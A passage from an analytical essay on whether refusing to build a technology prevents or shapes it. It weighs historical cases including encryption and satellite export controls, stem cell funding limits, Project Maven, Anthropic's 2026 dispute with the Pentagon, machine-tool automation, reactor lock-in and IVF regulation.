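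The list of 148 cases also leaves out the inventions that people could have made and didn't. Nobody keeps a list of those, but one would have to count them to know whether invention usually follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives the example of the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom. It appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for some five thousand years. As far as anyone can tell, they hadn't refused to build it but just hadn't thought of it. The flying shuttle is therefore a good counterexample to "soon", but it isn't evidence about refusal.

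### The technologies nobody built

Maas's main point is that historians can see little evidence of restraint. A weapon cancelled at the planning stage leaves at most a file in an archive, with none of the factories, battlefields and museums that a completed weapon leaves behind. People who judge by what surrounds them will therefore underestimate how often others have held back. Maas has catalogued "about 160 candidate cases" in which people delayed, declined or abandoned a technology.

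The cases are mixed. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States gave up Project Westford, a plan to protect its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

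Many of these technologies may have disappeared because they worked badly or cost too much. If so, dropping them took no restraint, and they tell us little about a technology that works well. Maas concedes that this seems to have been the reason in some cases, whether or not the people involved judged correctly. Some of his other claims are also open to doubt. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the limited range of their batteries seems at least as likely a cause. He also lists "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban", which the village surveys contradict. Maas describes his 160 cases as candidates and says many need much more analysis, so they are best treated as a list to investigate.

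Still, the objection is hard to apply fairly. Once a government cancels a project, nobody finds out whether further work would have solved its problems, and people can easily assume afterwards that it never could have worked. Early jet engines and telephones also worked badly at first. Maas argues that in at least a few cases the main reason for restraint was worry about risk, a treaty commitment, a country's reputation or public pressure. Those cases matter most here because even one, if well documented, would disprove the claim that restraint is impossible.

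He doesn't think the historical record makes restraint on AI likely. Unilateral restraint seems to have been easier when development was long and uncertain and yielded nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. He considers these conditions weak or absent in AI.

### Wheels, concrete and the charge that the claim cannot fail

*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, answers the Mechanize essay point by point. Drago also has a product to promote, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work for individual users. His best example is the Aztecs, who, like their neighbours, knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys but never used it for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, and carried goods along them on foot. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals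 that could pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He also notes that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues that it is circular to identify civilisations by their stone monuments, armies and bureaucracies and then find that all civilisations have them. A fair comparison would include societies such as Cahokia, in North America, which grew large and hierarchical without writing. The surviving record is also lopsided. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down. Maas argues that evidence from premodern societies should be considered even when those societies look nothing like the modern world.

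He is right that it counts against a universal law of convergence. But premodern divergence depended on distance. The peoples of Mexico could do without carts because nobody with carts lived nearby, whereas today engineers everywhere can hear of a useful invention once someone has made it. People now have less room to differ than these examples suggest, as Dafoe's mechanism also predicts.

Drago's more damaging charge is that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can explain any outcome. If a technology arrives, they can say it offered a decisive advantage, and if it doesn't, they can say the advantage wasn't decisive or not enough time has passed. Their response to the example of human cloning does take this form. To make the position testable, they would have to say in advance which technologies offer a quick and overwhelming advantage, and how many years without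 those technologies would count as evidence that the position is wrong.

Drago also argues that if a good substitute makes a technology easy to restrain, people who want to restrain one can start building the substitute. Renewable energy was once no real substitute for coal, but governments subsidised it for years while it was uncompetitive, and now it competes on cost. Building a substitute is slow and doesn't always succeed, and nobody has shown that it would work for advanced AI. But because people can build substitutes, the set of technologies they can do without is not fixed.

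His complaint about recruitment is weaker. He asks why Mechanize needs to hire anyone to bring about automation if it is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues have a consistent answer: they are hiring to make it happen sooner. But they then have to concede that people's choices affect the date.

### "Eventually" and "soon"

Most of the evidence for the arrival premise is about what eventually happened. Roman concrete came back, Japan rearmed and Mexico City is full of cars. These cases are much better evidence that a technology will arrive eventually than that it will arrive soon, and the difference is large even when eventual arrival is almost certain. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody builds a technology, and that widespread refusal would reduce this to 1 per cent. In a third case, the chance starts at 5 per cent but halves every ten years, because substitutes improve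 or the people with the skills retire. The table gives the chance that the technology has arrived by a given time in each case.

| Chance of arrival in each year | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 64% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1 per cent | 18% | 39% | 87% |
| 5 per cent at first, halving every ten years | 54% | 63% | 64% |

In the first two rows, the technology will probably arrive eventually, but the average wait is 20 years in one and 100 in the other. In the third row, there is about a 36 per cent chance that it never arrives. It is therefore safe to assume that the technology will arrive eventually only if its yearly chance of arriving does not shrink towards zero.

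For some technologies it rises instead. Dafoe points out that researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to use them well. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody will probably find what works. That limits how long an AI breakthrough can be delayed if it needs only cheap equipment. Breakthroughs that still need enormous, expensive computers can be delayed longer, since few people can afford them. Drago believes that a handful of choices, such as Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, and the falling price of computing suggests that others might have caught up within years. But even a few years would be a far longer delay than Gray's withdrawal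 could have caused.

People could use such a delay to develop safeguards first. Dafoe observes that somebody could have invented the seatbelt before the car, and then drivers would not have waited decades for it. He is cautious about how often this can be done, because it requires finding two workable paths in advance and correctly predicting where each one leads. It is easier when the danger is already known and only the safeguard is missing. In that case, a technology that arrives twenty years late may arrive with the safeguard already developed.

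## How much of the refused work do others take up?

The second premise of the argument against refusing is that others will take up the refused work. This is a claim about how much of the work they take up, separate from whether the technology arrives. The usual evidence, a rival that signed the contract or a foreign firm that won the order, doesn't establish that amount, because the rival may have been growing anyway or may have dropped other work to make room.

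### The comparison that gives a rate

The replacement rate is the extra work others do because of a refusal, divided by the amount of work refused. Calculating it requires knowing how much work they did after the refusal and how much they would have done without it. Suppose a company stops making 100 machines a year, and output elsewhere then rises from 400 machines to 460. If the other makers would otherwise have stayed at 400, the rate is 60 per cent. If they were already expanding and would have reached 440, the refusal caused only 20 of the extra machines, and the rate is 20 per cent. If a recession would have cut their output to 360, they replaced all 100 machines, and the rate is 100 per cent.

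Researchers have to estimate what others would have done without the refusal. They can model the market with and without the refusal, or they can compare the field with a similar one that the refusal didn't affect, assuming that the two would otherwise have developed alike. Both methods need a lot of data, and there is hardly any for most refused technologies. Climate economists have much more because they have spent years on a very similar question.

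### Carbon leakage

When a country caps or taxes its emissions, opponents often say that polluting factories will move abroad. Carbon leakage is the share of a country's emissions cuts offset by the resulting increases elsewhere. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions abroad rise by 27 tonnes as a result, leakage is 27 per cent.

In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. Leakage can happen because regulated firms lose customers to foreign rivals or build their next plant elsewhere. It can also happen through fuel prices. If regulated firms burn less coal, coal becomes cheaper and others burn more. Leakage is negative when a policy also leads to cuts elsewhere, such as when cleaner technology spreads. Firms covered by the Tokyo and Saitama schemes, for example, also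 reduced emissions at sites the schemes didn't cover.

In the 25 modelling studies that gave comparable figures, leakage ranged from about −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent. Studies of what happened after schemes began mostly found less. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no statistically significant effect. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, uses records from 49 countries and 14 manufacturing sectors between 2000 and 2020. It estimates median leakage at about 3 per cent and mean leakage at 14 per cent. The mean is higher because leakage was much greater in some places and industries, such as small open economies and basic metals.

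These low figures partly reflect mild policies. In the early phases of its carbon market, the European Union gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave, so they had little reason to go. Trade studies also miss some of the leakage. Chen and colleagues found clearer evidence that firms shifted investment away from regulated areas, even under Chinese pilot schemes with an average price of only about $5 a tonne. A factory built elsewhere may run for decades, so leakage through investment could grow long after a study ends.

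Leakage also depends on how many countries take part. In the models, covering a further 10 per cent of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points. Paroussos and colleagues (2015), whose work the review cites, estimated that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 per cent to 3 per cent if China, the most likely replacement producer, joined the European Union in cutting emissions.

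A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a cut helps the climate at any leakage below the break-even rate of 100 per cent. Daubanes and colleagues (2021) put leakage at 42 per cent when American power stations switched from coal to gas, but warned that growing coal exports and gas production might push the total above 100 per cent.

The percentages don't apply to other technologies, because a steelworks is expensive to move, while software costs almost nothing to copy. But estimates range this widely even in a field with good data and standard models, so a confident claim that others will replace all of the refused work needs strong evidence.

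### Encryption export controls

For most of the second half of the twentieth century, the United States treated encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 they could fairly easily export software with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a code. Diffie and Landau (2000) estimate in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit message in about a month. The government wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. Americans could still buy strong encryption at home, so the refusal covered only sales abroad.

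Critics said that foreign customers would just buy from someone else. The best-known evidence comes from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), in which Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. The researchers found the 149 additional products in three weeks and expected a longer search to find many more.

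Some foreign sellers clearly benefited from the American rules. The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than the export versions of American web browsers offered. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, though encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The Finnish company SSH listed its freedom from American export restrictions as one of six reasons to buy its product.

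But a count of products doesn't give a replacement rate. It leaves out how many copies each company sold, and it includes products that foreign firms would have made even without the controls. The internet was creating new demand for encryption everywhere, and the researchers expected the number of American products to have risen too. They recommended combining their count with economic data to explain the growth. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study.

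Three years earlier, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, had concluded in *Export Controls* (1996) that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide and that foreign vendors had "yet to fill the void". Most customers wanted encryption built into their ordinary software, and American companies made most of that software. Foreign firms mainly sold separate security programs, which were less convenient. The company that ran the earlier product survey had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. Some brochures described serious weaknesses, such as a British program that accepted a single-character key, though the committee didn't think American security programs were better on average.

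The committee was cautious about crediting the controls with limiting the use of encryption abroad. Few people used it in the United States either, so foreigners may have gone without it because they didn't care about security. The replacement rate also varied with the buyer. The controls made no difference to the major powers, which could replace American encryption completely with their own, but a small company might wait until its word processor included encryption.

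Diffie and Landau judge that U.S. export controls on encryption worked for forty of their fifty years. The controls also weakened security at home, because companies that earned half their revenue abroad often preferred to make one exportable version for everyone. By the late 1990s online commerce had greatly increased demand for encryption, and programmers around the world were sharing source code that no single company controlled. The government largely gave up the controls in January 2000. A few months later, when the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, the United States loosened its rules again.

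American companies themselves supplied some of the replacement. Hoffman and colleagues report that firms such as Sun and RSA bought expertise abroad and kept it there so they could ship products from countries with looser rules. Seventeen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 546 foreign products, hardly any of them from the earlier list. Far more people were using encryption by then, so the number of products is a poor guide to how much encryption people use.

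Replacement was partial in 1996, after decades of controls, and was probably growing quickly by 1999. Nobody knows the rate.

### Satellite export rules

In March 1999 Congress moved the licensing of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls* (2000) records. Congress acted on fears of Chinese espionage. The move put satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which treated them as weapons even if they only relayed television.

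American companies then lost much of the market. Their share fell from 75 per cent before the change to 45 per cent within two years, according to figures from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). An industry column in Satellite Today (2000) reported that their share of orders for geostationary satellites fell from 75 per cent in 1995–99 to 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000.

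How far the American share fell depends on the starting point. The Space Review puts the average share before 1999 at 83 per cent, while CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives 63 per cent for 1996–98. A single satellite cost between $200 million and $500 million, and five companies dominated the business, so a few orders could change the shares a lot, especially over seven months.

Market shares also have a more basic flaw as a measure of replacement. They always add up to 100 per cent, so every point that American firms lose goes to somebody else, even if customers order fewer satellites. Worldwide revenue from making satellites did fall, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. Suppose customers used to order 100 satellites, 75 of them American, and now order 80, of which 36 are American. The replacement rate depends on why total orders fell:

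| Reason for the fall in orders | American orders without the rules | Other orders without the rules | American orders lost | Orders others gained | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules put customers off | 75 | 25 | 39 | 19 | 49% |
| Demand was falling anyway | 60 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 100% |

The American share falls from 75 to 45 per cent in both rows, but others replace half of the lost work in the first and all of it in the second. The real fall in revenue began in 1999, too early for rules that started in March to explain all of it, so the second row is probably closer to the truth. Both rows assume that American firms would otherwise have kept their 75 per cent. If European rivals were catching up for other reasons, the rules caused less of the loss.

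There is direct evidence that the rules caused some of it. Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) describes how Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, modified its standard satellite to avoid the American parts that the rules covered. Customers could then launch it on Chinese rockets without American permission, and the Indonesian operator Indosat planned to do so in 2009. Com Dev, a Canadian supplier that used to buy a lot of American material, cut back because licences took too long.

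Foreign firms won much of the lost business within two years, but they took most of a decade to stop relying on the controlled American parts. The customers may not come back. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department when Congress changed the rules, told Satellite Today (2011) that the industry had "permanently lost" its share. He was by then president of a group that lobbied for exporters. Foreign firms replaced much of the lost work and may have replaced all of it, but the evidence doesn't establish a rate.

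### Limits on stem cell funding

The best-designed study of a refusal to support research concerns human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. The policy still allowed scientists to derive and study new lines with other money.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what would have happened without the limits. They took the main stem cell papers published before the policy from a 2001 government report and traced every later paper that cited them. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. It was also a recent discovery, but the policy didn't affect it. They compared how American and foreign research developed in the two fields before and after 2001. If a worldwide trend was reducing America's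 share of biology research, it should have appeared in both fields.

Furman and colleagues found that American stem cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the level they expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. They attribute the almost complete recovery at elite universities to new sources of funding. Scientists at less prestigious universities had fewer alternatives, and their output recovered less. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues declined less than purely American ones.

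The study measures American output relative to output abroad, after American scientists had found whatever other money they could. The limits encouraged independent research in countries without restrictions, and any extra foreign research would widen the gap even if American scientists published as much as before. Some of the 35 to 40 per cent shortfall could therefore be growth elsewhere. The shortfall alone doesn't give a worldwide replacement rate, which also depends on how much research the limits initially stopped and how much foreign laboratories added because of them.

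The result also depends on RNA interference being a fair comparison. If American laboratories took up that field unusually fast, American stem cell research would look worse beside it. Furman and colleagues tried several other comparison groups, which reduces this concern. They acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure of research.

In the first two or three years of the funding limits, scientists in the United States replaced only part of the lost stem cell research. After about six years, replacement was nearly complete at the best universities. How much foreign laboratories replaced is unknown. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to find ways round funding limits most often when a field is exciting, other money is available and most scientists disagree with the reason for the limits. All three conditions held for stem cells, yet the limits still had a large effect for several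 years.

### Project Maven and the dispute over Anthropic's limits

Two refusals to supply AI to the American military are harder to measure because much of the work is secret. The first concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help drone operators identify objects in video. After its employees protested, Google announced on 1 June 2018 that it would not renew its contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working until March 2019 and had not ruled out other military AI contracts. Leaked emails had shown that Google executives hoped the project would grow to $250 million a year.

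The Pentagon easily found other suppliers. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google executive Kent Walker told staff in March 2019 that a new technology vendor for Maven had passed Google's own ethics review, so Google apparently had some part in the handover. Data Center Dynamics reports that Microsoft took on related contracts worth $30 million in 2019 and Amazon $20 million in 2020. The Next Web (2019) reported in December that the data company Palantir was also building AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon.

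The programme therefore continued with little or no gap, and its main buyer never stopped wanting it. But we can't tell from the $50 million that went to Microsoft and Amazon how much of Google's work they replaced, because both companies already sold services to the government and might have won some of those contracts anyway. It is also unclear whether the new suppliers' AI was as good as Google's would have been, or whether they accepted different limits on its use. Other suppliers replaced Google quickly and probably almost fully, but the effect on the quality and pace of the work is unknown.

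The second refusal was about how a product could be used. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the defence department (now called the Department of War), told officials to require that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court record to summarise what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on the 6th the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

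By early May, within ten weeks of Anthropic's refusal, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for "any lawful purpose" or on similar terms (Fortune, 2026). Google did so about seven years after its work on Maven ended. Replacing software takes longer than signing contracts, and the 180-day limit suggests that officials expected the removal of Claude to take months.

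In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one of the department's two designations was unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude posed a security risk. The ruling also restricts contractors' use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

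Anthropic had refused only two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and was willing to continue with the rest. The department replaced Anthropic across all its work, so rivals gained far more than Anthropic had turned down. The new contracts permit any lawful use, but it is unknown whether the military has applied the rivals' models to either refused use.

The department's response may also have discouraged other refusals. Fortune notes that Google could defend its deal to its employees by arguing that refusing the terms carried serious legal and business risks. A buyer with that much power can raise the replacement rate by punishing one supplier to deter others from refusing. If all the leading AI companies had refused together, though, the Pentagon would have had much weaker alternatives, at least at first.

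### Replacing a seller and replacing a research team

When a company refuses to sell something that its rivals already make, the customer can buy it from one of them. The Pentagon could do this because several companies had capable AI models, and satellite buyers could turn to established European manufacturers. These suppliers already had the knowledge, equipment and staff, so the refusals mainly changed who got paid.

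Replacement takes longer when a product depends on something that rivals don't have. Foreign firms could write a strong encryption program in 1996, but they couldn't easily put it into widely used American software. European satellite makers had competing designs but still needed American parts. Export controls on advanced AI chips are harder to get round than controls on software because very few factories can make such chips.

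A scarce research team is harder still to replace. A new employer can hire scientists quickly only if enough of them already have the right skills, and training new ones takes years. If the employer hires them away from similar projects, the refused work continues but other work stops, so the net replacement is smaller. This loss is easy to miss because the new team publishes its results, but nobody reports the experiments its members would have done elsewhere.

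The stem cell study is the closest of these cases to research of this kind, but it measures the effect of losing a funder. The scientists wanted to continue, and those with the best reputations found other money. New funding would have been much less useful if the scientists had refused to do the work. The Maven protests were closer to that situation, since Google's own engineers objected, but the Pentagon could turn to other companies that already had engineers. None of these cases shows how much of the work others would take up if the few people who know how to do it refused.

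## Does it matter who builds it?

Even if others take up all of the refused work, refusing does more harm than taking part only if they do the work worse. The shaping premise is that they would, and it requires that builders can choose between workable designs and that their choices last. Riders influenced the bicycle's design mainly as customers. The history of automated machine tools is better evidence about builders, because companies had two working designs and dropped one.

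### Numerical control and record-playback

A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, cuts metal into parts, and until the 1940s a skilled machinist usually guided it by hand. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes two ways of automating the job. General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed the first, record-playback, in 1946–47. A machinist made the first part while the system recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape produced identical copies. The second, numerical control, replaced the machinist's demonstration with a program, which someone in an office wrote by translating the drawing of a part into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

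The American military spent at least $62 million on numerical control of machine tools between 1949 and 1959. By 1953, only one machine-tool builder had invested its own money in it. In 1955 the air force agreed to pay for more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories, when only one complete machine existed. It also pushed contractors to adopt APT, a programming language that could guide a cutter along five axes but needed a large computer and mathematically trained programmers. Noble argues that for about a decade this held back simpler languages that small workshops could have used.

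Noble thinks managers also preferred numerical control because it took decisions away from machinists. General Electric began its automation project soon after machinists led the biggest strike in the company's history. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control put management in charge of the process, and asked why management shouldn't have that control.

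Noble concedes that record-playback couldn't make the most complex aircraft parts, and that numerical control was expected to save more on labour and tooling. His case is therefore strongest for the simpler parts made by small workshops, which never got the chance to buy record-playback.

The managers didn't get everything they wanted from the design. The new machines still needed skilled attention, and operators often turned the speed dials down to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate. At a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers often locked the controls of later, computerised models so that operators couldn't edit the programs. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, with a similar workforce and the same types of machine, operators edited programs routinely. Their union was powerful and had hired a government computing centre to study the technology.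 People who had no part in building the machines still changed how the machines affected their jobs, so joining the builders isn't the only way to shape a technology.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

A builder's choice matters more if it is hard to reverse. Some technologies have increasing returns, meaning each adoption makes them more attractive to the next adopter. This happens because makers learn to build them better, or because users benefit from having the same equipment as everyone else. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive before any rule about which side of the road to drive on. Once slightly more drivers use one side, the rest follow, and a dog running into the road might have decided which side it was. The island is then locked in, because no driver gains by switching alone.

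Lock-in can also favour the worse of two designs. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces an example from a 1989 article by Arthur. Design A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Design B is worth only 4 at first but rises by 3 with every ten. After 90 adoptions, A would be worth 19 and B would be worth 31. But the first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the next adopter, so nobody adopts B.

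Someone who prefers B could pay each early adopter the difference in value between A and B to choose B, until B catches up. The table shows the cost, based on Arthur's figures and assuming nobody else adopts A in the meantime.

| Earlier adoptions of A | Value of A to the next adopter | Adoptions B needs to match it | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 63 |
| 30 | 13 | 30 | about 140 |
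| 90 | 19 | 50 | about 383 |

Acting at the start costs about a sixth as much as acting after 90 adoptions. This is the best argument for getting involved early, though an early builder may settle a design for reasons unrelated to its merits. The railway engineer George Stephenson set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he was used to that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers have favoured a wider gauge, yet more than half of the world's railway routes now use his.

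Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, applies the theory to the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its core and slow its neutrons. The design dominates nuclear power although, according to Cowan, people consider it inferior to others. He attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. Hyman Rickover's navy reactor team then adapted a naval design for the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* recounts that the station was running less than four years after construction began. In those years gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

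The navy needed an engine for a submarine and was not concerned with cheap household electricity, but it unintentionally had an enormous influence on civilian nuclear power.

### Were the winning designs simply better?

Critics of both histories think the winners had real advantages. In *Continuous Path*, a thesis on automation in Britain, Hamilton (1997) calls numerical control "technologically superior" to record-playback. A machinist could manage at most three axes at once, so a recording was limited to three. Skilled labour was also becoming more expensive. Four British companies worked on automatic machine tools in the mid-1950s without any obligation to use the American air force's language. Three chose numerical control. The fourth, Alfred Herbert, developed a record-playback system but abandoned it at the research stage, and was selling numerical control by 1964.

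Hamilton reports that the British companies started work in response to enthusiastic press accounts of the American machines, so their choice of the same design isn't independent evidence that it was better. He also cites a 1963 survey of 17 British installations, in which parts made by numerical control cost on average about half as much as the same parts made by earlier methods. The survey didn't test record-playback, so it doesn't settle which design was better either. Hamilton suggests that record-playback may have disappeared mainly because the media made it look old-fashioned.

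In The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, a businessman in the trade, disputed Noble's account of how numerical control affected workers. He wrote that small workshops had embraced the technology, and that he had never seen it succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows replied that plants with more than 100 employees owned 60 per cent of the machines, but agreed that prices were falling and that small workshops were buying a growing share. Even if the air force and large firms chose the original design to suit themselves, its effects depended less on their aims as others bought it.

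The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object to the lock-in argument more generally. They argue that if people can see that B will eventually be better, its owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They doubt that a market often stays with an inferior design that somebody could profitably have replaced. Puffert replies that early buyers and sellers usually can't tell which design will be better. His reply is persuasive for new technologies, but it also means that a careful builder may back the wrong design.

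However, the shaping premise doesn't depend on the worse design winning, because two designs can be equally efficient and still benefit different people. A factory might have made simple parts at the same cost with either kind of machine tool, but its machinists would have had much more say with one than the other.

Britain's reactors offer a rough test of Cowan's argument, because in the 1960s the government chose a British gas-cooled design over American light water. The economist David Henderson estimated in 1977 that the choice had cost the country up to £2.1 billion. Kay writes in *Britain’s ‘great leap forward’ was start of nuclear power failure* that the seven stations took an average of 20 years to complete. On these figures, light water looks like the better design.

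Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* doubts the comparison, because Henderson had to guess what light-water reactors would have cost in Britain. On his assumptions, Sizewell B, the light-water reactor that Britain later built, should have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices. It cost £2 billion. Sizewell B was Britain's first reactor of its kind, and later copies might have been cheaper, but nobody built any. Delays and overruns also don't show how much of the fault lay with the design and how much with the management.

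The British episode does show how long a builder can keep to its own design. Thomas Kelsey's *When Missions Fail* (2023) recounts Henderson's view that state engineers who favoured the British design had monopolised the advice reaching ministers. Because the government was paying, the engineers' preference survived for about fifteen years, but in 1980 the government turned to the American design.

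A private company without that protection would have had to give way much sooner. If customers can compare designs and one is clearly cheaper or more powerful, every company has to offer it or lose orders, whatever its founders believe. This competitive selection among designs makes an early place in the market worth little to someone who wants a different design. A company can then keep a costly safety feature only if customers will pay for it or the law requires it of everyone. AI companies that hope to start a "race to the top" in safety face the same difficulty.

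### Embryo research in the United States and Britain

A refusal may also affect who sets the rules. From 1975, American regulations required an ethics board to review any application for federal funding of research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. In 1979 the board concluded that such research could be acceptable, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and never replaced it, so it could not fund any IVF research. Congress removed the requirement in 1993, but since 1996 it has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos.

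Private clinics went ahead without federal money. The first American IVF baby was born in Virginia in December 1981, and a large industry followed. A 1992 federal law requires clinics to report their success rates, and federal rules cover matters such as testing donors for disease. But no federal agency licenses fertility clinics or decides which embryo research private money may support. State law and professional guidelines govern much of the rest.

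In Britain, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended in 1984 that Parliament create a licensing authority and forbid research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 did both. It is a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence, whether the work is publicly or privately funded.

The clearest difference in outcomes is in the number of twins and triplets, the main health risk of IVF. Transferring several embryos at once can raise the chance of pregnancy, but multiple births are more dangerous for mothers and babies. The British regulator restricted how many embryos clinics could transfer and later set them a target for multiple births. Multiple births fell from about 28 per cent of IVF births in the 1990s to 6 per cent in 2019. American doctors had guidelines that nobody could enforce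 nationally, and in 2009 a Californian patient gave birth to octuplets after her doctor transferred twelve embryos. American rates later fell a long way too, as techniques improved and doctors changed their practice, so the British rules probably brought the improvement forward but were not its only cause.

British law also forbids clinics to select an embryo's sex except to avoid disease, while many American clinics sell the service. Some patients will see that as an advantage of the American system. But the British system hasn't always been more restrictive. In 2015 Parliament allowed clinics to use a donor's mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell's energy) to prevent inherited disease. That December, Congress stopped the American drug regulator from considering such treatments. By then, a New York doctor's team had used a version of the procedure, transferring the embryo in Mexico,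 and the baby was born in April 2016.

The American government's refusal to fund IVF research does not by itself explain why it lost control of the technology. Britain's Medical Research Council also refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, the pioneers of IVF, in 1971. They carried on with private money, and the first IVF baby was born in England in 1978. Unlike the United States, Britain later set rules for private clinics as well as public laboratories, in the 1990 Act.

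Federal funding might have given the American government some influence, since it can attach conditions to its grants and laboratories without grants may adopt them too. Those conditions wouldn't have bound a clinic that took no federal money. Disputes over abortion made funding and legislation difficult in the United States, so the refusal to fund may have resulted partly from whatever prevented a licensing law.

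### SCoPEx and Stardust

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Researchers at Harvard planned a small outdoor study, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A balloon about 20 kilometres up would release at most a couple of kilograms of a substance such as calcium carbonate and measure how the particles behaved. An independent committee advised on whether and how to proceed.

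In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people, and Swedish environmental groups objected, and the committee recommended postponing the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having flown the balloon.

Stardust, a company with operations in Israel and the United States, has been developing its own reflective particle and a system for spreading it from aircraft. In October 2025 it announced $60 million in new investment, bringing its total to about $75 million, and said it hoped to begin outdoor tests in 2026. Stardust plans to sell the technology to governments and says it would deploy it only under their direction. Critics object to the company's secrecy and to investors who profit only if governments use the technology.

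The replacement rate was probably close to zero, meaning that Harvard's withdrawal did little or nothing to bring in Stardust, a less open company. Stardust's founders started it in 2023, after the setback in Sweden but before Harvard cancelled the experiment, and there is no good public evidence that they or their investors were responding to either event. SCoPEx researchers would have published measurements of a few kilograms of material, while Stardust wants a complete system that governments could buy. Investors who wanted such a system would still have wanted one if the balloon had flown, and encouraging results might even have attracted more of them.

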